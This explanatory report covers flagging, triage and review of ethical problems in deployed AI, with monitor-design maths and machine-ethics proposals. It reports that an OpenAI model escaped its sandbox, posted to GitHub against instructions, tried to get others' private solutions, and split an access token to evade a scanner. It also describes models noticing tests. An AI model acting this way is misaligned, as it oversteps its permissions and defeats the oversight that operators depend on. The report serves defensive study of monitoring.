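# Flagging unanticipated ethical issues in deployed AI systems: live monitoring, human review and later analysis

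## What is being flagged, and what happens to a flag

An unanticipated ethical issue is a wrong or morally doubtful action by a deployed AI system that no rule, category or test written beforehand describes. For example, a chatbot that advises people on state benefits may answer every question correctly and still put eligible people off applying. Developers and the organisations that run such systems therefore keep monitoring them after release. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, examines what the system does and decides whether to raise a flag, which is a record that an action or series of actions may be a problem. People review some of the flags, and confirmed cases lead to retraining and new tests.

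The duty to monitor a deployed system has some basis in law. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists what an institution must be able to do once a system is in use: observe it, detect harm, preserve evidence, notify the people affected, and alter or withdraw the system. The European Union's AI Act requires post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government comes closer to covering unanticipated issues, because it requires agencies to monitor outcomes on a schedule to guard against unintentional ones (quoted in Shen, Tao and colleagues, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, 2023).

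### Why tests before release miss things

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the plainest reason, which is that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter. Developers test a sample instead, usually a fixed set of tasks that they write after finding a failure and rerun on each new model. These tasks are good at detecting when an old failure returns, but they cannot detect one that nobody has seen.

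Even a well-aimed test can mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to tailor their behaviour to the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though models with better test scores still tended to do better in practice. Even before any testing, developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across real uses, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report*.

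New models can also behave in ways that earlier ones did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a barrier in their sandbox, the sealed environment in which they work, they stopped and went back to the user, but this model kept trying. On one task it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on the public site GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour.

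### Three cases

Some of the problems that monitors find are already known in the field. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks women's CVs below equivalent CVs from men. Anyone in the field would recognise the fault and could name a test for it, but the firm never ran the test, or a new version of the tool reintroduced the bias. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), a study of a public catalogue of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, attributes such repetition to developers not knowing what will go wrong once a system is in use, so the same risks recur and nobody properly addresses them. Strictly, these problems fall outside the definition of an unanticipated issue because tests for them already exist, even if the developer did not expect them.

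A known kind of problem can also turn up in a new setting. In a medical example from Shen and colleagues, an algorithm predicts the cost of patients' care without bias, but its users treat predicted cost as a measure of illness. Minority patients with poorer access to care spend less on it, so they appear healthier than they are. Everyone involved knows about racial bias, but a check of the cost predictions would find none.

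The benefits assistant is an example of the remaining case, a problem nobody had named. Its replies could all be true and polite, but mention the length of the form and the penalties for a wrong answer before mentioning the entitlement. People with a good claim would then give up. No single reply would break a rule, and few testers would have thought to write a rule against the pattern.

A new kind of problem is hard to tell apart from an old kind in a new setting, because in hindsight people can usually find a rule broad enough to cover the case. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI models searched ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour without a list of failures to look for. In one conversation, the assistant had helped a user, step by step, to make a girl they were interested in cry. In another, it ended eight consecutive turns with the same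 offer to continue, which is harmless once but irritating when repeated. Probably nobody had written a test for either, but Sheahan could match both to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The first fell under a ban on negativity toward individuals, and the second was a borderline breach of a rule about redundant text. Most of the problems the search found would count as violations of the Model Spec, which is some reason to think that old kinds in new settings outnumber new kinds. However, the search began from users' worsening mood, so it would miss wrongs that leave the user content.

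### Malfunction, breach, misuse

The benefits assistant could also go wrong in more familiar ways. Losing a completed form is a malfunction, because the system fails to do what its builders meant it to do. An outsider who copies the applicants' records commits a security breach, and an applicant who gets the assistant to invent payslips is misusing it. In the discouragement case, the system treats the applicant wrongly even though the software runs as built, nobody has broken in and the user is honest.

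Real cases often belong under two headings. One user in Sheahan's collection asked the assistant to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant complied, though it had earlier cautioned against asking for money. Sheahan classes this as human misuse if the user meant to deceive, but the reversal also looks like a fault in the assistant. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms. Without asking for clarification, the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows with no backup, which could be called a bug or carelessness. OpenAI's long-running model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, which was both an attempted security breach and, in ordinary moral language, cheating.

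Legal definitions of an AI incident differ in how much of this they cover. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes violations of human rights in its definition, and the EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A benefits assistant that drove away disabled applicants might qualify under either, but only after the harm had happened, since both exclude near misses. It would not qualify under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk.

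Developers' own monitors tend towards the Californian approach. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the AI reviewer in OpenAI's internal system looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. A reviewer looking for these could read everything the benefits assistant wrote and find no reason to flag it.

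### The path of a flag

Suppose, however, that the agency running the assistant has a monitor that checks for a wider range of problems. It flags that a woman who qualifies for a carer's payment left the conversation after the third warning about penalties. This step is detection, and it need not be automatic, since the woman herself might complain. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents they analysed in generative AI cloud services. That figure covers service incidents in general, but ethical problems with diffuse effects are, if anything, harder for a program to detect.

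The next step is triage, which means deciding which flags people review first, later or not at all. A program or staff member discards the obvious false alarms and rates the rest by severity, meaning how bad the harm is or could be. Priority also depends on time sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes with each hour that review is delayed. A claim with a Friday deadline, for example, is highly time-sensitive. A caseworker then reads the conversation and judges whether the assistant did wrong. If the decision is beyond the caseworker, he or she escalates the flag to someone with more authority, expertise or power to intervene.

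Few flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that the AI developer Anthropic has published about its own internal use. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automated filtering and AI summaries, staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

If the caseworker confirms the problem, the agency intervenes. It might pause the assistant, hand its conversations to human advisers, or roll the system back to an earlier version. It should also ring the woman. Pistillo and colleagues divide the time this takes into three delays: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

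Intervention deals with the case at hand. Post-hoc analysis, the study of stored records after the event, is meant to establish what caused the problem and how many applicants it affected. This can take a lot of work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the research organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR gave much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

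OpenAI's handling of its long-running model illustrates the last stages. After the failures during internal use, OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into tests to run on later versions, called incident-derived tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long tasks, and trained them to remember better. It also added a monitor that follows an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its steps on a task. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

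All of this is OpenAI's own account, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI rated everything the new safeguards missed as low severity, but one of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. If severity includes the damage that could have happened, that rating looks too low.

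### What each check can still prevent

A blocking check can stop an action before it takes effect, so only this kind of check can prevent the first harm. The simplest kind, which Bengio and colleagues mention, requires the user to confirm an agent's plan. Automatic checks mostly judge one action at a time, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that an agent can keep looking for a way around them. OpenAI's model did this when a scanner blocked it for using an access token. It split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

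Live monitoring lets the system keep working and can raise an alert within minutes. The alert comes too late to prevent the first action but may stop later ones, and the monitor can assess a sequence of actions that each look innocent alone. OpenAI's new monitor works this way and can also pause a session while the user reviews it. How much an alert can still prevent depends on the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post its model had made, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries on that benchmark cite it.

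By the time of post-hoc analysis, the harm has usually already happened. Analysis can still help prevent the next instance, and some of the damage can be undone if the people affected can still get redress. Some problems only become visible at this stage. The spreadsheet macro looked like a reasonable answer until the user ran it, and the benefits assistant's effect would show up only across hundreds of abandoned claims. But analysts can only search the records that someone kept. Shen and colleagues ask what data an operator should log now so that a group nobody has yet defined, such as people who share two protected characteristics, can later contest how the system treated them. They leave the question open, and keeping everything would reduce privacy.

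### Rare problems and staged checks

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real problems that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real problems. A monitor with excellent recall can still have very low precision, and usually does when problems are rare.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are problems. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, it adds 9,999 false flags, and a reviewer who opens a flag at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a problem. A second check that examines only the flagged actions, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, would leave 81 true flags and about 500 false ones.

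| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | about 500 | about 14% |

The number of flags left for the reviewer has fallen from about 10,000 to fewer than 600, which is why developers build monitors in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for instance, lists four automated layers before the human response.

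*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that probe software for weaknesses, gives the general rule. A check's likelihood ratio is the share of real problems it passes divided by the share of harmless cases it passes. The odds that a flag is real are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each check in turn. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the first check multiplies them by 90 and the second by 18, giving about 0.16 to 1, or 14%. In the paper's own case, the problem is much more common, at one in twenty, and a second check raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57.

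The multiplication holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. Two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and *Agentic Security* recommends a second check that differs substantially, such as in the model's provider or the type of evidence. If the second check shared enough of the first one's mistakes to keep half of the false flags instead of 5%, precision in the example would be 1.6%.

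Using stages also saves compute. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, needs little enough compute to run on everything, while a large language model needs too much. The second stage can also take cases that the first did not flag. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes sending on the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, where the probe is least certain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds and passes cases that score between them to a language model.

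Later stages can't recover problems that an earlier stage missed. In the example, the first check misses 10 problems and the second discards 9 more, so recall falls to 81%. Designers therefore set the first stage to flag generously, and some also audit a random sample of unflagged activity. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic its first layer clears on for further review, and that some kinds of traffic skip that layer altogether. Even a 5% sample can easily miss rare problems. In the example, it would contain nearly 50,000 unflagged actions and, more often than not, none of the 10 missed problems.

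Adding monitors to catch unexpected problems also adds false alarms. Shen and colleagues warn that monitoring many measures at once can overwhelm engineers with them. Ten independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 96,000 of the million actions. The calculation also assumes that someone can identify the 100 problem actions. If nobody has yet recognised the benefits assistant's warnings as a problem, they count among the 999,900 harmless actions, and a monitor that misses them all still has a measured recall of 90%.

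## Designs proposed by machine ethics and software engineering

Whether a monitor flags the benefits assistant's warnings depends on what it compares them with. Researchers in software engineering and in machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical principles into machines, have proposed several kinds of comparison. Most developers' monitors check for deception and unauthorised action, but these designs also cover privacy, dignity and people's freedom to choose. Most of the designs still need someone to describe beforehand what counts as wrong, though they differ in how precise the description must be.

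| Design | What it examines | What it compares this with | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforcement | Conditions derived from sensors | Written ethical rules | The system carries out a required action |
| Continuous ethical validator | Results of the system's decisions | Ethical requirements | Developers receive an alert about that version |
| Ethical core | A copy's behaviour in simulated dilemmas | The known right answer | The system shuts down |
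| Permission for critical actions | Each planned action | A threshold of potential harm | A person approves or rejects the action |
| Run-time negotiation | Circumstances and people's preferences | Other people's preferences, within legal limits | The system looks for a compromise |
| Ethical black box | Whatever its designers chose to log | Nothing at the time | Investigators search the log later |

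### Enforcing written rules

Rule enforcement is the most fully developed of these designs. It uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule pairs a situation with a required action and then lists exceptions, each with a required action of its own. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. The rule for exercise sessions, slightly reworded, is:

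- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient has done too few repetitions, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask on the screen how the patient wants to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

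In the formal version that the software runs, the opening condition C₀ and the exceptions C₁, C₂ and C₃ form a chain. The robot carries out the action attached to Cᵢ when every condition from C₀ to Cᵢ is true and the next one is false.

For example, a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, so the robot encourages him. He stays in his chair, which makes C₂ true, and the robot asks how he wants to continue. He replies that his knee hurts. All four conditions are then true, so the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

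If the same patient finishes all ten repetitions and then complains about his knee, C₀ is true because he is not exercising, but C₁ is false because he has not done too few repetitions, so the chain ends there. The robot waits a minute and shows him the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues put the physical check last so that the robot would not interrupt a session whenever a patient merely lacked motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. A patient who completes the set with a moderately sore knee never reaches the physical check, and his problem is not severe enough for the ordinary programming to handle.

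Three components apply the rules while the robot works. The first turns sensor readings into conditions (a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm, for example), the second works out which rules apply, and the third converts the required action into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned. De Sanctis and colleagues describe the robot as moving through an "ethics state space", which includes only the facts that matter to ethical principles. It has three regions:

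- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies.
- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the first region by doing what the rule requires.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. It may have no rules, fail to do what a rule requires, or have rules that do not cover the situation.

An unanticipated issue belongs in the third region because no rule covers it. The software cannot detect this because it registers only that no rule applies, which is also true when the robot is behaving well. The definition of the first region assumes a complete set of rules, but De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be incomplete.

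The evaluation used 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions. The software selected the required action in every case, and the robot received it after 76.1 milliseconds on average. But the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so a case in which someone completed ten repetitions and had a sore knee would have counted as a pass as long as the software followed the rules. The result therefore shows that the software applies the rules faithfully, but not whether the rules are good.

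They also tested larger, artificial sets of rules, and processing time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. This may not matter for nine rules, or for the 39 in the largest published set they used for comparison, but it could matter to anyone who tried to cover unanticipated issues by writing rules for every situation they could imagine.

Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rule set in interviews. One helped add a missing rule about a patient who complains of tiredness during an exercise. So outside review can find gaps before release, but the interviewees all worked in fields related to computer science, and they included no patients or nurses. They also disagreed about the existing rules. Two thought withholding a patient's data when consent is missing protects the patient's autonomy, while another thought it merely follows the law.

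De Sanctis and colleagues ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. The prototype does not yet handle time limits, although the exercise rule begins with one. Staff can load new rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software, which is more useful for handling flags. Once a nurse has reported the sore knee, someone can write a rule for it and put it into use the same day.

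### Checking results against requirements

A SLEEC rule has to describe the situation in which something could go wrong. Stating the result a system should produce, then checking whether it does, takes less foresight. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reusable designs drawn from 205 academic works and 69 other sources, includes a component that does this, the "continuous ethical validator". The validator compares the results of a deployed system's decisions with ethical requirements, at intervals the operator can set. When a predefined condition holds, it sends the developers feedback tied to the current version and an alert that the system may need rebuilding.

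Tying feedback to a version helps developers find the cause of a problem, because an AI system's data, model, code and settings can all change between releases. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping a linked record of all four. They also suggest giving a new version to a small group of users first, while everyone else keeps the old one. If complaints rise only in the small group, the new version is the likely cause, and the operator can return those users to the old version.

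A second paper by the same group, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), explains what the validator should measure. It distinguishes a system's outputs, which developers score with measures such as accuracy, from its outcomes (whether the system behaves and decides responsibly). The group found that existing work on continuous monitoring deals mainly with outputs.

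A check of the benefits assistant's outputs would find no fault, because its answers are all accurate. But the agency could require that at least 60% of the eligible people who consult the assistant go on to apply. If the figure fell to 45%, the validator would send an alert, even though nobody had foreseen that the order of the sentences might put people off. A check on outcomes can therefore detect an unforeseen cause of a harm that someone did foresee. The alert would not identify the sentences responsible, so post-hoc analysis would be needed to find them. The check also depends on the agency having thought to count applications.

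The catalogue's commercial examples measure narrower things. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor tracks changes in a model's bias, and Qualdo tracks data quality and model drift. These examples show that companies sell such tools, but they are not evidence that the tools find many ethical problems. In their 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues also warn that a validator is difficult to use for ethical risks that are hard to quantify. The risk that the assistant will treat applicants disrespectfully is surely hard to quantify.

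### Testing a copy of the running system

An operator who learns of a serious problem may need to stop the system, and some researchers have worked on keeping this possible. A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent interruptions because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong proposed ways to keep certain learning methods from producing this behavior. Riedl proposed moving the system into a simulated world when an operator presses the stop button, without the system detecting the change, so that it would not learn to associate the button with lost reward.

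Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, accept for the sake of argument that such buttons work. They object that someone must notice a violation before pressing the button, and the proposals do not explain how. By the time someone presses it, the system may have done damage and learned other bad habits that nobody has noticed. Their example is a self-driving car that stops recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions because recognising them slows it down. The objection gets some support from the OpenAI run that went on for hours after a monitor had flagged it.

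Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath an AI system that keeps testing the system during its working life. The system can neither detect nor change the core. At random intervals, the core matches a simulation to what the system is currently sensing, makes a copy of the system and connects the copy to the simulation. It then gives the copy an ordinary task that involves an ethical problem with a known right answer, while the original carries on working. If the copy behaves properly, the core discards it. If not, the core brings any machinery the original controls to a safe state, then shuts down the original too.

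One example is a rescue robot whose goal is to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible. The robot learns that it can improve its results by wounding healthy people and reporting them. In a simulated disaster with a healthy bystander, the robot's simulated copy would probably do the same, and the ethical core would shut the robot down. The designer needs to know that rescue robots should not injure people, but does not need to foresee that its goal could lead this robot to do so. In this respect the ethical core covers more than a SLEEC rule, which has to name the situation.

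The design depends on the copy being unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Arnold and Scheutz recognise that a copy that detected the simulation could behave well for the test, leaving the original free to continue. They argue that cheating would still be hard, because a computer can generate a dilemma along with its answer more easily than it can work out the answer from the dilemma alone. They support this with an analogy to simple programs that generate complex patterns, but do not prove it. Current language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so the assumption that the copy cannot tell looks less safe for them than for a rescue robot.

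Arnold and Scheutz also admit that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour, and that they have no method for judging harms that take a long time to appear. A way of distributing resources might look fair in a short simulation but cause severe shortages over several years. Similarly, the benefits assistant would give simulated applicants accurate and polite answers, and it would pass the test unless the simulation included people who get discouraged as easily as real applicants do.

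### Asking people

A system can ask a person about an action instead of comparing it with a rule or an answer. But asking about every action would save nobody any work. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, give the example of a household robot that asks for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner. They propose that an AI agent ask only about critical actions. An action's criticality is a number that measures its potential harm, from 0 (minimal) to 1 (extremely high).

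The score measures potential harm because judging actual harm may take as much intelligence as choosing good actions in the first place. If a user tells the agent to send a secret military report to "B.M.", the harm depends on who B.M. is, but the agent only needs to recognise that the action could be harmful and ask. Every harmful action should therefore score high, but some harmless ones will too. For example, putting detergent in the laundry might score as high as putting it in a salad.

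Spielberg and Azaria suggest calculating three scores and combining them, for example by taking the highest. The first is high when a destructive verb applies to something valuable, so it is high for smashing a laptop but not for smashing a banana. The second is high when the action involves a dangerous object. The third is high when the action involves a person or thing that the operator has listed as especially valuable. This last score covers cases that require common sense. For example, it may be freezing outside, but nothing in the words "put the baby on the balcony" suggests danger. If the operator has listed the baby, the system will still ask the operator a question.

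To set the score above which the agent asks permission, several people would vote on which actions in a sample should require it. The threshold would be the highest score that still leaves a chosen share of the actions the majority selected, such as 95%, above it. If the majority selected 200 actions, the agent would ask about at least 190 of them. This procedure sets recall in advance, measured against majority opinion, but does not control precision. An agent with a poor model could reach the same recall by asking about nearly everything.

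The operator's list is the part most likely to help with unanticipated issues, because the operator has to foresee who might suffer but not how. The benefits agency could list carers and have the assistant ask a caseworker before each reply to a carer. However, the caseworker would see one accurate, polite reply at a time and would probably approve them all, since the harm comes from the sequence. Spielberg and Azaria claim that asking about every step guarantees that the agent never pursues a harmful one. That is true only if the person always recognises the harm, and human reviewers make mistakes. Spielberg and Azaria also left a model for calculating criticality to a later paper.

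The catalogue by Lu and colleagues also includes a channel through which users and operators can, without being prompted, question a decision or report complaints, failures and near misses. The woman who gave up her claim for a carer's payment could use it to complain that the assistant had made her feel like a suspect, whether or not anyone had defined this as a fault. But someone who left the conversation believing that she did not qualify would have no reason to complain.

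Complaints may also conflict, and then someone has to decide between them. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that designers cannot settle all such conflicts before release, because people's ethical preferences differ and change with circumstances. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the fixed limits that come from law and safety requirements, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that must obey aviation law but also balance data quality against the privacy of nearby residents and disturbance to wildlife. The right balance may change with the season or when the drone leaves a nature reserve and approaches houses.

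Autili and colleagues want such systems to negotiate these trade-offs while running. Designers would specify how the drone learns people's preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, but not which compromise it reaches. The drone would also record the preferences and circumstances behind each decision so that an auditor could check the decision later. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest a more modest version for their care robot, in which the patient could negotiate over the action that a rule requires.

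A negotiating system could respond to an objection that no designer had thought of, if someone raised it and the system could represent it. But some of the people affected cannot or do not take part, and the applicants whom the benefits assistant discouraged would be among them. Autili and colleagues recognise this problem but leave open how to represent these people. Existing negotiation software also deals mostly with prices, whereas Autili and colleagues do not want to reduce privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single score. They also ask how a system could learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it. They present the paper as a research agenda and offer no concrete solutions to these problems.

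### Recording for a later inquiry

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's ethical black box, like an aircraft's flight recorder, logs what a system does so that investigators can examine the record after something goes wrong. In the 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues specify an immutable log, which nobody can alter afterwards. They expect it to help with accountability and legal compliance, but also to slow performance and add development work.

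The black box records the system's behaviour without checking it at the time, so it needs no definition of wrong behaviour and raises no flags. This makes it well suited to investigating unanticipated issues, but only after someone has become suspicious. For example, a charity might notice in March that fewer carers are claiming their payment. Investigators could then search several months of conversations for a pattern nobody anticipated when the agency launched the assistant. The discovery would come too late for a carer whose deadline passed in January, unless the agency agreed to reopen her claim.

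The designers still have to foresee what investigators will need. A log of the assistant's conversations would show who stopped replying, but not who later applied by post. The roadmap also describes a "cross-system auditor", which keeps an unalterable log across several systems and could link the conversations to the postal applications. Lu and colleagues rate it as less widely applicable than a black box in a single system, and warn that it could expose private data. This would particularly concern applicants for a carer's payment, because the combined record might include details of someone else's illness.

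### The argument that monitoring is impossible

All these designs assume that monitoring can work at least some of the time. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict all its capabilities before they appear. He defines monitorability as the capacity to observe, understand and predict a system's behaviour in order to identify advanced capabilities and possible unsafe effects and intervene before they occur.

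Yampolskiy also gives a formal version. Let U be the set of advanced capabilities that a system might show. For every input, the monitor must predict which subset of U will appear. If U has 20 members, it has 2²⁰ subsets, or slightly more than a million, and each further capability doubles the number. Yampolskiy uses this to illustrate how hard the task is. The number of subsets alone is weak evidence of difficulty, however, because a monitor might be able to predict each capability separately.

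His argument from emergent behaviour is stronger. Safe components can interact with one another or with their surroundings in ways that nobody can predict by examining each component separately. He adds that people react more slowly than software and may not understand what an advanced system is doing. He thinks AI monitors would not solve the problem, because his argument applies to any monitor. He also cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's conclusion that an observer cannot always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will obey a given set of rules in every interaction.

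These arguments concern perfect prediction, which most monitors do not need. A live monitor can reduce harm without predicting anything or finding every problem, as long as its flags help people prevent some problems from recurring. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people may be able to predict the development of specific capabilities. He also recommends an "AI observatory", where developers, researchers and policymakers would pool what they learn from monitoring.

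Partial monitoring offers less protection when a harm is irreversible, since a single missed case may be enough to cause it. Its overall recall may also overstate how much it helps with unanticipated issues, because the problems it misses are more likely to be of kinds its designers never considered.

### Demand and evidence

Some practitioners were asking for continuous ethical checks before most of these designs appeared. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency between February and April that year. They found that interviewees strongly wanted to keep monitoring and validating AI systems after release, but that the standard methods for running machine-learning systems offered little guidance on how to do so. Teams often did a risk assessment once and then forgot about it. One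 interviewee said "there's only so much you can think ahead" about how a system might fail.

One interviewee wanted technology that would signal when a system was still compliant but drifting towards a limit, which is close to what the continuous ethical validator does. Another was concerned about a disease-risk model built on ten-year-old data, which is more a matter of accuracy than of ethics. Someone else wanted unalterable logs, so that nobody could tamper with the evidence after a failure. One interviewee, however, said that whether a system still worked in ten years was outside the team's control and not something to care about.

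This is weak evidence about developers in general, because the interviewees all worked for one organisation, mostly on research projects, and had received a summary of Australia's AI ethics principles before the interviews. Lu and colleagues don't say how many wanted continuous monitoring. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, but human-centred values, which include people's rights and autonomy, came up in only three. These figures suggest that the interviewees mainly wanted familiar kinds of check. The interviews also predate the widespread use of chatbots and AI agents. The same group's later catalogue was an attempt to supply some of the missing guidance.

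The literature offers mostly arguments that a design is coherent and demonstrations that engineers can build it. Arnold and Scheutz, for instance, explain how a robot could keep working while the core tests its copy, and De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated their design with one rule on one robot. Neither kind of evidence can show how many real ethical problems a design would catch in use, or how many false alarms it would raise. To find out for the care robot, researchers would have to put it to work with patients, take a random sample of the sessions in which no rule applied, and have nurses check whether the robot had treated any of those patients badly.

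## Which flag should be reviewed first

Many of these designs end with a person reading a flag, such as an alert, a complaint or a request for permission. When flags arrive faster than people can read them, the reading order affects how much harm continues in the meantime. That order should depend on confidence (the probability that a flag is real), severity and time sensitivity, though these can conflict.

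Suppose the benefits assistant wrongly told a man last month that he did not qualify, and his right to appeal has since expired. The harm is severe and undisputed, but reviewing the flag an hour later makes it no worse. An insulting phrase in the assistant's greeting does little harm to each reader, but if a thousand people open the assistant every hour, another thousand see the insult for each hour that review is delayed.

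Common measures of risk do not account for time. According to *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of a training course on EU law, the AI Act and the EU's data protection law (GDPR) both treat risk as an event's likelihood combined with its severity. Spielberg and Azaria's criticality score also omits time, but this matters little because their agent waits for the operator's answer. Under live monitoring, a late review can lead to more harm than an early one.

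### A rule for steady harm

In the simplest case, a problem does harm at a constant rate until the review of its flag ends. Suppose flag i marks a real problem with probability pᵢ, a real problem does harm hᵢ per hour, and the review takes sᵢ hours. One reviewer handles all the flags, and no new ones arrive. If the review of flag i ends at time Tᵢ, the total expected harm is the sum of pᵢhᵢTᵢ over all the flags.

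To find the best order, compare two neighbouring flags, i and j. If the reviewer takes i first, j waits an extra sᵢ hours, which adds pⱼhⱼsᵢ to the expected harm. If the reviewer takes j first, i waits an extra sⱼ hours, which adds pᵢhᵢsⱼ. The pair takes the same total time either way, so the other flags are unaffected. Flag i should therefore go first when

pᵢhᵢ / sᵢ > pⱼhⱼ / sⱼ.

Any list that breaks this rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the total expected harm. Repeating these swaps eventually sorts the flags from highest to lowest ph/s, so no other order has a lower expected harm.

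Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits Smith with suggesting the rule for a fixed set of jobs, and Cox and Smith with extending it to jobs that arrive at random. Queueing theorists call it the c-mu rule, where c is the cost of an hour's delay (here ph) and mu is the number of jobs a server completes per hour (here 1/s). The rule also works well for a team. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research project that ended in 1990, found it nearly optimal for a batch of jobs shared among several machines, even when the exact length of each job is unknown.

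For example, a caseworker at the benefits agency has three flags to review. The units of harm are arbitrary.

| Flag | p | h | s | ph/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: condescending replies to older applicants | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B: replies that put carers off claiming | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| C: unnecessary questions about medical history | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The rule gives the order C, B, A. The reviews end after 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 hours, so the expected harm is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 + 1.8 × 4.5 = 13.6 units. Reviewing the flags in order of confidence (A, C, B) nearly doubles the expected harm, to 25.9 units, because B and C continue during the three hours the caseworker spends on A.

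Reviewing the flags in order of severity (B, C, A) gives a loss of 14.1 units, which is close to the best order's loss only because B is quick to review. If B took six hours, the loss would be 48.1 units in order of severity and 35.8 in the best order (C, A, B).

To apply the rule, someone must put every harm on the same scale and decide, for example, how many condescending replies are as bad as one abandoned claim. Autili and colleagues objected to reducing privacy and fairness to a single score, and the same objection applies here. The rule also minimises total harm regardless of who suffers it. If flags like B and C kept arriving, the caseworker might never reach A, and older applicants would face condescension indefinitely. An agency could prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every flag, though total harm would be higher.

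### Deadlines, finished harm and pauses

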